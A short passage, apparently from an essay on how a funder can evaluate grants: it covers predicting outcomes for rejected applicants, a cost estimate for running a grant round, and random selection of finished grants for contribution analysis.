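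To learn about those, the funder should also make predictions for the applicants it rejects, and check a year or two later what happened to their causes. None of this requires a long evaluation of every grant. The center's director guessed that a professional analyst could write criteria and run one grant round in about three months for $50,000. The funder could save full contribution analysis for a few finished grants and choose them at random, as Oxfam did, so that nobody can pick only successes to evaluate.
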